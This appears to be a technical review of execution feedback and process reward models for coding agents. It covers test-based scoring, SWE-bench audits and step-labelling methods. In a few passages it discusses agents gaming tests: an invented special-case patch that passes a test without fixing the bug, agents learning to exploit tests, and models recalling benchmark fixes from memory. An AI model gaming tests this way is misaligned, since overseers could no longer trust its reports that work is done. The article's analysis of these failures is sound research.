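# Execution feedback and learned step judges for coding agents

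## How a coding agent works and where it can be given feedback

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. It can search the project's files, open and edit them, and run commands, and it stops when it writes a closing message instead of calling another tool. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. People use these agents to fix bugs and add features, and a single task may take dozens of actions. Some of those actions will be mistakes, and the agent's own report of success is weak evidence, so people who build or run agents want another signal of how the work is going.

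*Execution feedback* is the output from compiling a program, executing it or running its tests. A *learned step judge* is a second model that reads the agent's work and scores single steps or unfinished attempts without running anything. If it was trained for this purpose, researchers call it a process reward model (PRM). An engineer can use either kind of feedback to pick the best of several finished attempts, steer an attempt still under way, or train the agent.

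### The loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the basic cycle. The model receives the request, descriptions of its tools and the history so far. It replies with text, tool calls, or both. The surrounding program runs the calls and returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. One round trip of call and result is a turn. In Anthropic's example, a request to fix the failing tests for an authentication file takes four turns. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads the file and its tests, then edits the file and reruns the tests successfully, and finally reports back.

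The word "turn" has no settled meaning. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses it for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A narrower sense, covering one tool call and its result, is more useful for discussing feedback because each result brings new information and someone could step in after each one.

The full record of one attempt, with the model's reasoning, its actions and the outputs it received, is a *trajectory*. The part of it up to a given turn is a *prefix*, and the model that chooses the next action is the *policy*. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, write the prefix after t turns as

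h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t),

where x is the task description, a_1 the action of turn 1 and o_1 the output that came back. The name is close to literal. Codex appends each tool output to the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again, so that, as Bolin notes, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, at least until the history grows too long and Codex condenses it.

A prefix contains only the files that the agent opened and the outputs that it asked for. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) likewise models agents as acting in an environment that they observe only in part. Anyone who judges an attempt from the prefix alone also sees only part of the project, and may miss a mistake because the code that would expose it is in a file that the agent never opened.

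### Terminal reward and step value

Coding agents are usually scored after they finish an attempt. SWE-bench, the standard example, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Each task pairs a real report from the code-hosting site GitHub (an "issue") with the change developers made to resolve it. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), the benchmark's builders ran the accompanying tests to confirm that they fail before the change and pass after it. The agent gets the issue and the old code but cannot see these *reference tests*.

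A patch succeeds only if the reference tests that failed at the start now pass and the others still pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that partial repairs, full repairs that break something else, and the absence of a valid patch all count equally as failures. The *terminal reward* is 1 if every reference test passes and 0 otherwise.

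So failed attempts that differ greatly can get the same score. Yao and colleagues describe two agents that both get 0, one that reproduces the bug and finds the responsible module but fails to finish, and another that browses unrelated files. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) tries to recover some of this lost information with a judge that can rank failed attempts by how close they came to the faulty code.

In the middle of an attempt, what one would like to know is the chance that it will end well. The *step value* of a prefix is that chance:

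V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, policy),

the probability that the policy, carrying on from h_t, finishes with a terminal reward of 1. The condition on the policy matters. A half-finished repair may be worth 0.9 in the hands of a strong model and 0.3 in the hands of a weak one, with exactly the same files on disk. Step value belongs to a piece of work and a worker together, and a judge that has learned it from one agent comes with no guarantee for another.

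A single trajectory is not enough to determine V(h_t), the probability of success from the prefix h_t, because it ends in only one success or failure. The standard way to estimate it, which *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes for written reasoning, is to restart from the prefix several times and calculate the fraction of continuations that succeed. If 3 of 8 succeed, the estimate is 0.375 with a standard error of about 0.17, so the true value could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. For a coding agent, every continuation also requires more tool calls and another run of the tests. Yao and colleagues consider the method impractical for long tasks.

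### Three questions about a step

People often conflate three things when they call a step "good". A step is valid if the command runs and the edited function does what the agent thinks it does. It makes progress if it brings the work closer to done. Step value concerns whether the step will lead to success.

The distinctions come from work on written reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) separates validity (the step contains no error) from utility (the step helps to reach the correct answer). It finds that the literature defines utility either as progress along a known solution or as the probability of reaching the correct answer from the current step. A solution can contain invalid steps and still reach the correct answer. The paper cites a finding from ProcessBench, a test of whether models can locate errors in mathematical solutions, that the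 share of solutions with invalid reasoning reached 51.8% among those that correctly answered olympiad-level problems.

The term "process reward model" covers both judges of whether a step is correct and judges of how likely it is to lead to success, as a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns, and confusing them matters in practice. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one judge on human labels of step correctness and another on how often continuations from each step succeeded. The success-trained judge had about three times as much data but was much worse at finding the first error, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on ProcessBench. It was slightly better at picking the best of eight solutions, at 65.9% against 64.9%, but that gap is too small to support a conclusion, especially as a plain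 majority vote among the eight answers got 66.2%. The large gap in finding errors is about what one would expect if the two judges had learned to predict different things.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines progress as the change in the likelihood of a correct response from before a step to after it, which is V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1}) in the notation above. The paper argues for measuring that change under a different policy from the one doing the work. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to agents and trains a judge on both value and progress. Its motivating example is a web agent that must leave a page to log in before it can post a comment there, so a necessary step looks like a move away from the goal. Strictly, the example is an argument against measuring progress by distance from the target page. A good estimate of step value would not fall on the way to the login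 page, because the agent cannot post without logging in.

Running code shows whether a step is valid, at least for the inputs tested. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using mechanical checks like this, including replaying tool calls, instead of judgments of plausibility wherever possible. Running code sometimes also shows progress, when a test that used to fail begins to pass. But success depends on what the agent will do next, which running code cannot show and a step judge tries to forecast.

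### Why step judges began in mathematics

In mathematics, the final answer is often easy to check, but the reasoning behind it is not. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used MATH, a dataset of hard problems whose answers a program can grade. A written argument can't be run like a program, though, and the team saw "no simple way to automate process supervision", so they had people label each step of the model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

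The judge trained on these labels scored a whole solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When used to choose among many candidate solutions, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than either majority voting or a judge trained on final answers alone. The training sets of the two large judges differed too much for a clean comparison, so the team repeated it with smaller models on identical data, and judging by steps still did better. One reason is that grading by final answer rewards solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

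Steps are also easier to label in mathematics than in code. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it is also wrong, so the judge only has to find the first error. Lightman and colleagues likewise did not label steps after the first incorrect one. The assumption fails when a coding agent deletes a bad edit, just as it does when a web agent clicks the wrong button and then goes back (Xi and colleagues' example). Because agents can undo mistakes, an early one lowers the chance of success, sometimes only slightly.

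Code seemed not to need learned judges. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common view that scoring an outcome in mathematics or code only requires checking it, and that learned reward models are for open-ended tasks. Code even seemed to have an advantage over mathematics, because a half-written program will often run. A developer could run the tests after every turn and score the step by how many passed, without human labellers or a second model whose scores might be wrong.

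### A bug fix in six turns

An invented example shows where that plan goes wrong. A scheduling library lets users write durations such as "2h 30m". Someone reports that the library reads "1d 2h" as two hours. The bug is in a helper function that returns a pair of numbers, hours and minutes, and silently drops the days. The task has 10 reference tests, and 8 pass at the start. One of the two failing tests uses "1d 2h", as in the report, and the other uses "3d".

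| Turn | What the agent does | Tests passing afterwards | Step value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Searches the project for code that handles durations | 8 | 0.42 |
| 2 | Writes a short script that reproduces the fault | 8 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Traces the fault to the helper function | 8 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Adds a special case for the text "1d 2h" | 9 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Removes the special case and makes the helper return days, hours and minutes | 6 | 0.80 |
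| 6 | Updates the functions that call the helper | 10 | 0.98 |

An observer with the reference tests would record the test counts after each turn, but the agent cannot see them. The step values, like the rest of the example, are invented. They represent what a perfect judge might give a competent policy.

Turns 1 to 3 don't change the library's code, so they can't affect any test result, and a score based on test counts gives them no credit. Yet they account for 0.25 of the total 0.58 rise in step value, because an agent that has found the helper function is in a much better position than one that hasn't.

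Turn 4 makes one more test pass, but its approach can't lead to a correct fix, because no list of special cases will cover every number of days. The agent's own script uses the example from the report and now prints the right answer, so the agent may well submit the patch and receive a terminal reward of 0. Yao and colleagues read real trajectories and saw agents recover from an unproductive search by opening better files but rarely give up a wrong idea about the root cause, so many agents would never reach turn 5.

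At turn 5 the number of passing tests drops to 6, its lowest point. The test that the special case had fixed fails again once the special case is removed. Two tests that had passed from the start now crash, because the functions they test still expect two numbers from the helper and get three. This is also the attempt's worst turn for validity, since the program ran at turn 4 and now does not. But the hard part of the repair is finished. Turn 6 does the routine work that remains, and four more tests pass.

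Adjusting the count does not help much. If the observer tracks only the two tests that failed at the start, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, and the count still drops by one at turn 5. If every turn instead receives the terminal reward of the finished attempt, all six turns get a 1, and the step that added the special case gets as much credit as the step that removed it.

A judge could improve on this without reproducing the last column of the table. Yao and colleagues observe that a judge choosing among prefixes of the same task only needs to rank them correctly. If one attempt is at turn 4 and another is at turn 5, a judge that scores them 0.7 and 0.9 makes the same choice as one that scores them 0.50 and 0.80. But if an engineer wants to abandon every attempt whose chance of success has fallen below 0.2, the scores must be accurate estimates of that chance.

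## Getting feedback by running code, and checking the tests

The test counts in the scheduling example come from a hidden set of reference tests, one of several sources of execution feedback available to developers and agents. Most of the others require fewer resources. The sources differ in how much of the program has to work before they provide any information, and in whether somebody has to know the right answer beforehand.

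### From the parser to a recorded run

A parser can check whether a file is well-formed code in a fraction of a second, without the project being installed. A compiler or type checker can also catch a function that receives the wrong kind of value. If the scheduling library is in Python, its files parse after every turn, including turn 4, when the fix is wrong, and turn 5, when the program crashes. A type checker could catch the mismatch behind that crash without running anything, but it would not catch the special case, which is well-formed code that implements the wrong rule. Syntax errors are a poor measure of work in progress, because a half-written file usually gives one whether the written half is good or useless.

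Interpreter output is what a program prints, or the error it raises, when it runs. An engineer first has to build a copy of the project with the right version of every dependency, but after that each run takes little work. In the example, the script from turn 2 prints two hours for "1d 2h", which confirms the bug. The crash message after turn 5 may be the most useful output of the attempt, because it points to the code that turn 6 has to change.

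*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen and Peng, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had reviewed. The test files that agents wrote contained far more print statements than assertions, and printed output is only useful to a reader who knows what it should be. One model, GPT-5.2, rarely wrote test files but still resolved nearly as many issues as the best of the six. An agent therefore shouldn't get credit just for writing a test.

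Most projects also come with their own tests, which an agent can usually run. These *regression tests* show whether an edit has broken something that used to work, such as the two callers that crash at turn 5. They already passed with the reported bug present, so they can't confirm that it is fixed, and an agent that changes no code will pass them all.

A model can write a *reproduction test*, which should fail on the faulty code and pass once the bug is fixed. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh et al., 2025) trained a separate testing agent that looks at the project's existing tests, runs code in the project and writes a script of ten varied tests. A reproduction test can be informative before any repair begins, because a failure that matches the bug report is evidence that the agent has understood the problem. After that, its result stays the same until someone edits the relevant code. If the test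 tries only "1d 2h", the special case at turn 4 will pass it.

Reference tests take the most work to obtain, because people wrote them alongside a known fix. They exist for benchmarks and training tasks, but a user with a new bug doesn't have them. During training, an engineer can run them on a copy of the project after each turn without showing the agent the results. Like the other tests, they provide no information about turns in which the agent only reads files.

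A *runtime trace* records every statement that a program executes and the values of its variables along the way. For "1d 2h", it would show the line where the helper drops the day, which a pass or fail result can't do. But a trace covers only the code that one input reaches, and it can be very long. *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that raw traces can make a model worse at repairing programs.

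### Scoring a turn by the share of tests that pass

With reference tests available, an observer can give every turn a number. Let f_t be the *pass fraction* after turn t, the number of passing tests divided by the total. The score of the turn is the change it made:

d_t = f_t − f_{t−1}.

In the scheduling example, f starts at 0.8.

| Turn | Pass fraction afterwards | Change in pass fraction | Change in step value |
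|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the duration code | 0.8 | 0 | +0.02 |
| 2. Reproduces the fault | 0.8 | 0 | +0.08 |
| 3. Traces it to the helper | 0.8 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 4. Adds the special case | 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.15 |
| 5. Rewrites the helper | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.30 |
| 6. Updates the callers | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.18 |

The two kinds of change have the same sign only at turn 6.

The changes in pass fraction add up to 0.2, the difference between the last value and the first, and the sum would be the same for any route from 8 passing tests to 10. The detour through broken code doesn't lower the sum, because turn 6 makes up for the loss at turn 5. Using one turn's score by itself causes problems, though, for example if someone stops the attempt at its lowest point.

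Another problem is that the pass fraction depends on how many tests happen to cover each behaviour. *CodeLift* (2026) notes that one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same function. It also notes that many of the tests may have passed before the agent did anything, so in the example an agent that does nothing scores 0.8.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) removes the free credit by multiplying the fraction of requested checks that an attempt satisfies by 1 if every regression test passes and by 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 checks without breaking any regression tests scores 0.25, and one that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 regression tests scores 0. The paper applies this rule to finished attempts. Applying it after each turn of the bug fix would give 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 1. Doing nothing no longer earns credit, and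 the score still drops at turn 5.

CodeLift changes the weights instead. It groups tests that fail on the same patches, groups patches that pass the same tests, and gives a group of tests more weight when fewer groups of patches pass it. Suppose the candidates are the four states of the scheduling library: unchanged, with the special case, with the half-finished repair, and fully repaired. Six of the ten tests pass on all four, so they form one group with little weight. The two tests of the callers fail only on the half-finished repair, so they form another group. The "1d 2h" test passes on two states. The "3d" test passes only on the full repair, so it gets the most weight, which is sensible because this test exposes the special case.

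CodeLift also scores snapshots of the project within an attempt, so a useful action, such as fixing a bug, keeps its credit even if a later action breaks something. In the scheduling example, it would still credit turn 4, when the "1d 2h" test begins to pass. Reweighting can correct for a surplus of easy tests, but turns 1 to 3 still get no credit.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) also weights tests by difficulty, and treats the ordinary pass fraction as the special case in which all weights are equal. It does not divide credit between turns, because each turn in its tasks produces a complete program that the full test suite can measure. That is reasonable for programming puzzles, but a coding agent may spend half its turns without producing a program.

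The evidence that partial credit improves training is mixed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the pass fraction with an all-or-nothing reward and found that the pass fraction led to faster learning early on. By the end of training, the pass fraction gave slightly better results for a single attempt but worse pass@k (the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts) for large k. CodeLift reports gains over both rewards for one, two, four and eight attempts. If those gains hold up outside its own experiments, plain pass fractions may do poorly more because they weight all tests equally than because they give partial credit.

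More frequent reward does not always improve performance. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied how often a model received reward in a text adventure game. With one training algorithm, the model scored 0.41 when reward came only at the end, 0.29 when it came about every three steps, and 0.58 when it came at nearly every step. With another algorithm, the corresponding scores were 0.35, 0.55 and 0.55. A game is very different from a software project, but its milestones are exact, so bad tests are unlikely to explain the drop to 0.29.

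### StepCoder and RLEF

Tests need a complete program to run, and two systems from 2024 show how researchers first dealt with this. Both were for programming puzzles, where the model writes one self-contained program.

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a program a reward of −1 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it runs but fails a test, and +1 if it passes every test. The scheduling library would get −0.3 from the start through turn 4, −0.6 at turn 5 and +1 at turn 6. These rewards distinguish between types of failure, but a program that fails one test gets the same −0.3 as a program that fails all of them.

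The model still got no reward until it had written a whole program, and it so rarely got a long program entirely right that rewards were rare. Dou and colleagues therefore gave the model most of a reference solution and had it write only the end. Once it succeeded often enough, they moved the starting point back to an earlier branch in the code, and continued until the model wrote the whole program from the description. This is similar to estimating a step's value by continuing from a prefix, except that the prefix is always good because it comes from a known solution.

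Their other idea was to leave code that the tests never ran out of the training update, since it could not have affected the result. In one of their examples, a test input reached only 75% of the program, so they left out the remaining quarter.

On APPS+, a cleaned-up set of 7,456 programming problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 29.2% of the test problems before this training, 31.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36.1% after StepCoder. StepCoder scored 34.6% without the moving start and 35.5% without the masking, so the masking added only 0.6 points. The problems had an average of three tests each, which a wrong program can easily pass.

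*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the way an agent works. The model wrote a program, and the system ran it on a few public tests and added any failures and error messages to the conversation. The model could then try again, with up to three attempts in total. At the end, the reward was +1 if the program passed every public test and a separate set of private tests, and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any reply without valid code. The model never saw the private tests, so it couldn't pass them by copying an expected output from an error message, as it could with the public tests.

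The model got no reward for passing more public tests along the way. It received the test results as text and had to learn how to use them. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, this training raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 27.5% to 40.1%, and of an 8-billion-parameter one from 10.5% to 16.0%.

Before the training, feedback barely helped. With a budget of three programs, the larger model solved 26.2% of the problems when it wrote the programs independently and 27.4% when it saw test results between attempts. GPT-4o did slightly worse with feedback than without. After training, the larger model solved 30.3% without feedback and 40.1% with it. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the real feedback with feedback on a faulty solution to an unrelated problem, the trained models became much worse at repairing their programs, so the content of the messages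 mattered. A model may therefore be unable to use the test output that an engineer adds to its loop. Today's models have had far more training of this kind than Llama 3.1, but an engineer can easily check whether a model uses the feedback by repeating the swap.

### Checking what a model believes its code does

ExecVerify uses execution traces to test whether a model understands a program. Tang and colleagues run a short program, record the trace and turn it into questions. For example, the model is given the program and its input and has to say which statement runs next, or what value and type a variable has at a given point. The trace supplies the answers, so nobody has to grade the model's reasoning.

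The reward combines these questions with a prediction of the program's final output:

R = 2[(1 − α)O + αW].

O is 1 if the model predicts the output correctly and 0 if not. W is the share of up to ten questions that the model answers correctly. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5. A model that predicts the output correctly and answers 7 of 10 questions correctly gets a reward of 1.7. If it predicts the wrong output but gives the same 7 correct answers, it gets 0.7, whereas a reward based only on the output would be 0.

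A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved its average score on code reasoning tests from 60.8 to 80.8, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 77.9. Much of the gain came from fine-tuning on worked examples and rewarding only final predictions, which together reached 76.3. The questions about intermediate steps added the other 4.5 points, mostly from one measure. Scores for predicting the path that execution takes through the program rose from 51.4 to 73.0.

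Tang and colleagues then trained the model to write code, with the fraction of tests it passed as its reward. The benefit of the first stage carried over to this task, but it was modest. The model averaged 57.1 on code-writing benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for a model that skipped the first stage and 54.9 for one whose first stage rewarded only final predictions.

The programs were Python functions of about ten lines, mostly without outside libraries, and Tang and colleagues list whole projects as future work. A more basic limit is that the interpreter checks steps in a program's execution, whereas a coding agent's steps include choosing which file to open. A model that can trace the duration helper perfectly could still fail the task because it never finds the helper.

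### How a test can mislead

Apart from the traces, all the feedback described so far depends on tests that pass correct code and fail incorrect code. A *false pass* occurs when a test passes an incorrect patch, and a *false failure* when it fails a correct one. Given one correct patch and one incorrect patch, a test can pass both, fail both, pass only the correct one, or pass only the incorrect one.

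| Result on the correct patch | Result on the wrong patch | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Favours the correct patch (a discriminating test) |
| Pass | Pass | None |
| Fail | Fail | None |
| Fail | Pass | Favours the wrong patch (a toxic test) |

The special case from turn 4 can serve as the wrong patch and the finished repair as the correct one. A test of "3d" is discriminating because only the correct patch passes it. A test of "1d 2h" doesn't help because both patches pass. But a model might write a test that calls the helper directly with "1d 2h" and expects the pair (26, 0), for 26 hours and no minutes. The special case returns that pair and passes, while the finished repair returns three numbers and fails. The test is therefore toxic, even though the duration it expects is correct. It would be harmless if the correct patch had kept the pair and included the days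 in the hours.

### Running the tests on code with a known status

The easiest way to check a new test is to run it on the faulty code, where it should fail, and then on code with a known fix, where it should pass. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team applies this rule to its training tasks and has an agent repair any test script that breaks it. Both runs are necessary. For example, a test with a typo will also fail on the faulty code, and only the second run shows that it fails on correct code too.

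Many generated tests fail this check. *REAgent* (2026) counts a test script as correct if its reproduction tests reproduce the bug and pass after the reference fix, and its regression tests pass both before and after it. When a model wrote the tests without further guidance, 12.97% of the scripts were correct. REAgent's method, which revises its output over several rounds, reached between 23.44% and 46.41%, depending on the model and benchmark. In R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues found that most of the generated tests they examined either passed on the faulty code, and so did not reproduce the bug, or failed on the correct fix, mainly because of errors in the tests themselves.

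A test can pass this check and still be useless for choosing between patches, as the "1d 2h" test is. The next step is to run it on plausible wrong patches, such as an agent's earlier failed attempts, which are conveniently available. Jain and colleagues did this for tests from their own testing agent, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an existing system called Agentless. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. With ten tests, that means at most one can affect the choice. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a few problems. On such a problem, a single toxic test can cancel the only discriminating one, which is partly why Jain and colleagues went on to combine tests with a learned judge.

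REAgent argues that imperfect tests still improve results, which is plausible because a useless test does no harm beyond using the compute needed to run it. But a new bug has no known fix to run the tests on. Developers can check that a test fails on the current code and that the failure matches the bug report, but they cannot measure false failures. The best substitute is to measure the test-writing method's error rates on old bugs with known fixes and assume they will be similar on new ones.

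### Comparing the tests with the task

Reference tests pass the two-run check by construction, but they can still be unfair because they may reject other correct fixes. To find this out, someone has to compare the tests with the task description.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

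One task, from the code checker pylint, requires a tool to read type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes one fault in a function, but its tests cover three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

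OpenAI picked tasks that o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500. Picking these tasks also helped the audit find false failures but made it poor at finding false passes, which would mostly be among the tasks that o3 solved.

OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce parts of the benchmark from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the project's release notes. An over-strict test can therefore favour a model that has seen the original fix over one that has worked out a different fix.

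OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and based on their reviews, 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

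The audit again found over-strict tests and requirements missing from the description. It also found descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The two kinds of review disagreed most about this last category. The engineers gave it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' review did so in 4.1%. A false pass is harder to notice than a false failure because it produces no error message to investigate. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no deeper review, so the true share with weak tests could be higher.

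Six engineers per task is too expensive for a training set with many thousands of tasks. The Qwen Team automated the comparison with what it calls an agentic quality judge, a model that explores the project, reads the tests and runs commands, then decides whether the description is clear enough and whether the tests match it. The team runs the judge several times per task and takes a majority vote.

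The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Precision* is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the humans agreed with, and *recall* is the share of the humans' positive labels that the judge found. On clarity, the best version had 97.3% precision and 92.2% recall. Judging whether the tests match the description was harder, and the best version for that, which also saw worked examples and the reference fix, had 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall. If a positive verdict means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks the judge approves on this point have tests that don't. These percentages fit a set with only 47 positive cases (41 of 47 is 87.2%). If the set is that small, small differences between versions of the judge reflect only one or two tasks.

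Even so, the filter seems worth using. *The Verification Horizon* reports that training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. It also reports that tasks the model never solved were much more often low quality than tasks it solved frequently, so keeping unsolved tasks because they look hard may mean keeping broken ones.

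### What a pass is worth

The error rates of a test suite do not by themselves give the chance that a passing patch is correct. That also depends on how often the agent is right. If the agent solves a share p of its tasks, and the tests pass a share s of correct patches and a share w of wrong ones, then

Pr(correct | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)w).

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, and the agent writes 2,000 patches. If it solves 30% of its tasks, 600 patches are correct and 570 of them pass, along with 140 of the 1,400 wrong ones. A passing patch is then correct 80% of the time. If the tasks are harder and the agent solves 5%, only 100 patches are correct and 95 of them pass, along with 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. A passing patch is then correct 33% of the time, even though the tests are the same.

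On the harder tasks, removing every false failure would raise the share of passing patches that are correct only from 33% to 34%. To get it back to 80%, an engineer would have to cut the share of wrong patches that pass, w, from 10% to 1.25%. When the agent usually fails, then, most of the effort should go into reducing false passes, which audits of failed attempts are least likely to find. A pass from a better agent is more trustworthy, unless the agent has also learned to exploit the tests, in which case w rises too.

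## Building and checking a learned step judge for code

To train a step judge, an engineer needs many prefixes and a target score, or *label*, for each. Lightman and colleagues paid people to write the labels for mathematics. For code, researchers usually compute them, and most of their methods run tests at some point. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in what a high label means.

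### Restarting the agent and counting successes

The most direct label is an estimate of step value from n restarts:

label(h_t) = (number of continuations that pass) / n.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used a variant of this in a system called AgentPRM, which is separate from Xi and colleagues' system of the same name. The agent plays ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It plays each game many times, and Choudhury looks for moments that several attempts share. The label for taking action a in state s is the average return of the attempts that did so:

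Q̂(s, a) = (1 / |G(s, a)|) Σ_G Σ_{k≥t} γ^(k−t) r_k.

G(s, a) is the set of those attempts, t is the turn at which each took the action, r_k is the reward at turn k, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, the label is the share of attempts that succeeded. For example, if five attempts pick up the same mug at the same point and three succeed, the label is 0.6. Choudhury then trains the judge to reproduce the labels. Because a step's value depends on the policy, each round of agent training begins with 10,000 new attempts and fresh labels.

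This shortcut is rarely available with coding agents, because two attempts at the same bug seldom have the same history after the first few turns. The engineer has to restore the project as it was at each turn and run new continuations from there. Suppose an attempt has 60 turns, and the engineer runs eight continuations from each, averaging 30 turns. That comes to 60 × 8 × 30 = 14,400 turns, or 240 times as many as in the original attempt, plus 480 runs of the tests.

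The estimates are still rough. With eight continuations per turn, each has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18, at a true value of 0.5. Differences between neighbouring turns are noisier. In the scheduling example, rewriting the helper raised the step value from 0.50 to 0.80, the largest gain of the attempt, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.23. Halving that error would take four times as many continuations.

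A judge can learn from labels this noisy because the errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many similar prefixes. The cost is harder to avoid. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, reduced it on real repository tasks by branching at no more than four turns per attempt. They chose turns where the agent was unsure what to do, with a preference for edits over reading. At each one they restored the project, made the agent take a different action and let it finish once. The credit for the original action is

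R(original attempt) − R(alternative attempt),

where R is the terminal reward. The result is 1 if only the original succeeded, −1 if only the alternative did, and 0 if they ended the same way. Li and colleagues trained the agent directly on these differences, without a judge. Training took 321 hours of H100 GPU time, compared with 188 when they used only final results. They also had to restrict themselves to 3,472 tasks that gave consistent results when rerun, since a restored project is of little use if the same commands then produce different output.

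### Searching for the line that ruins a program

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, worked with programming problems for which a model writes one program from top to bottom. They labelled the first m lines of a program as follows:

l_m = +1 if at least one of 20 sampled completions passes every unit test, and −1 otherwise.

The model cannot go back and change a line, so Dai and colleagues assume that if a prefix can't be completed into a passing program, no longer prefix can be either. They can therefore find the failure point by binary search. In their five-line example, they start in the middle, and some completion of the first three lines passes. No completion of the first four does, so lines 1 to 3 get +1 and lines 4 and 5 get −1. For a program of 60 lines, the search checks at most six prefixes and needs at most 120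 completions, whereas checking every line could take 1,200.

The label shows whether a prefix can still lead to a passing completion, not how likely it is to do so. A prefix with a 10% chance of success has an 88% chance of at least one passing completion out of 20, which would give it the same +1 as a prefix with a 90% chance. The rule would be even less informative for a coding agent, because an agent can undo its mistakes. The step value in the scheduling example never falls below 0.40, so all six turns would almost certainly get +1, including the one that adds the special case.

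Taking the best of 20 completions also magnifies the effect of weak tests. Suppose none of a prefix's completions are correct, but the tests pass 5% of wrong programs. A label based on the average would be about 0.05, close to the true value of 0. But if the completions' errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 passes, which gives the prefix a label of +1. Dai and colleagues argue that wrong programs are unlikely to pass because most problems come with several tests.

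### Altering a known solution

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that several tests may not be enough. Their system, PRLCoder, starts from a reference solution with lines s_1 to s_L and labels every prefix of it positive. A second model then rewrites one line, either to change what it does or to do the same thing differently. The label for the altered line s′_i is

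positive if s_1, …, s_{i−1}, s′_i, s_{i+1}, …, s_L passes every test, and negative otherwise.

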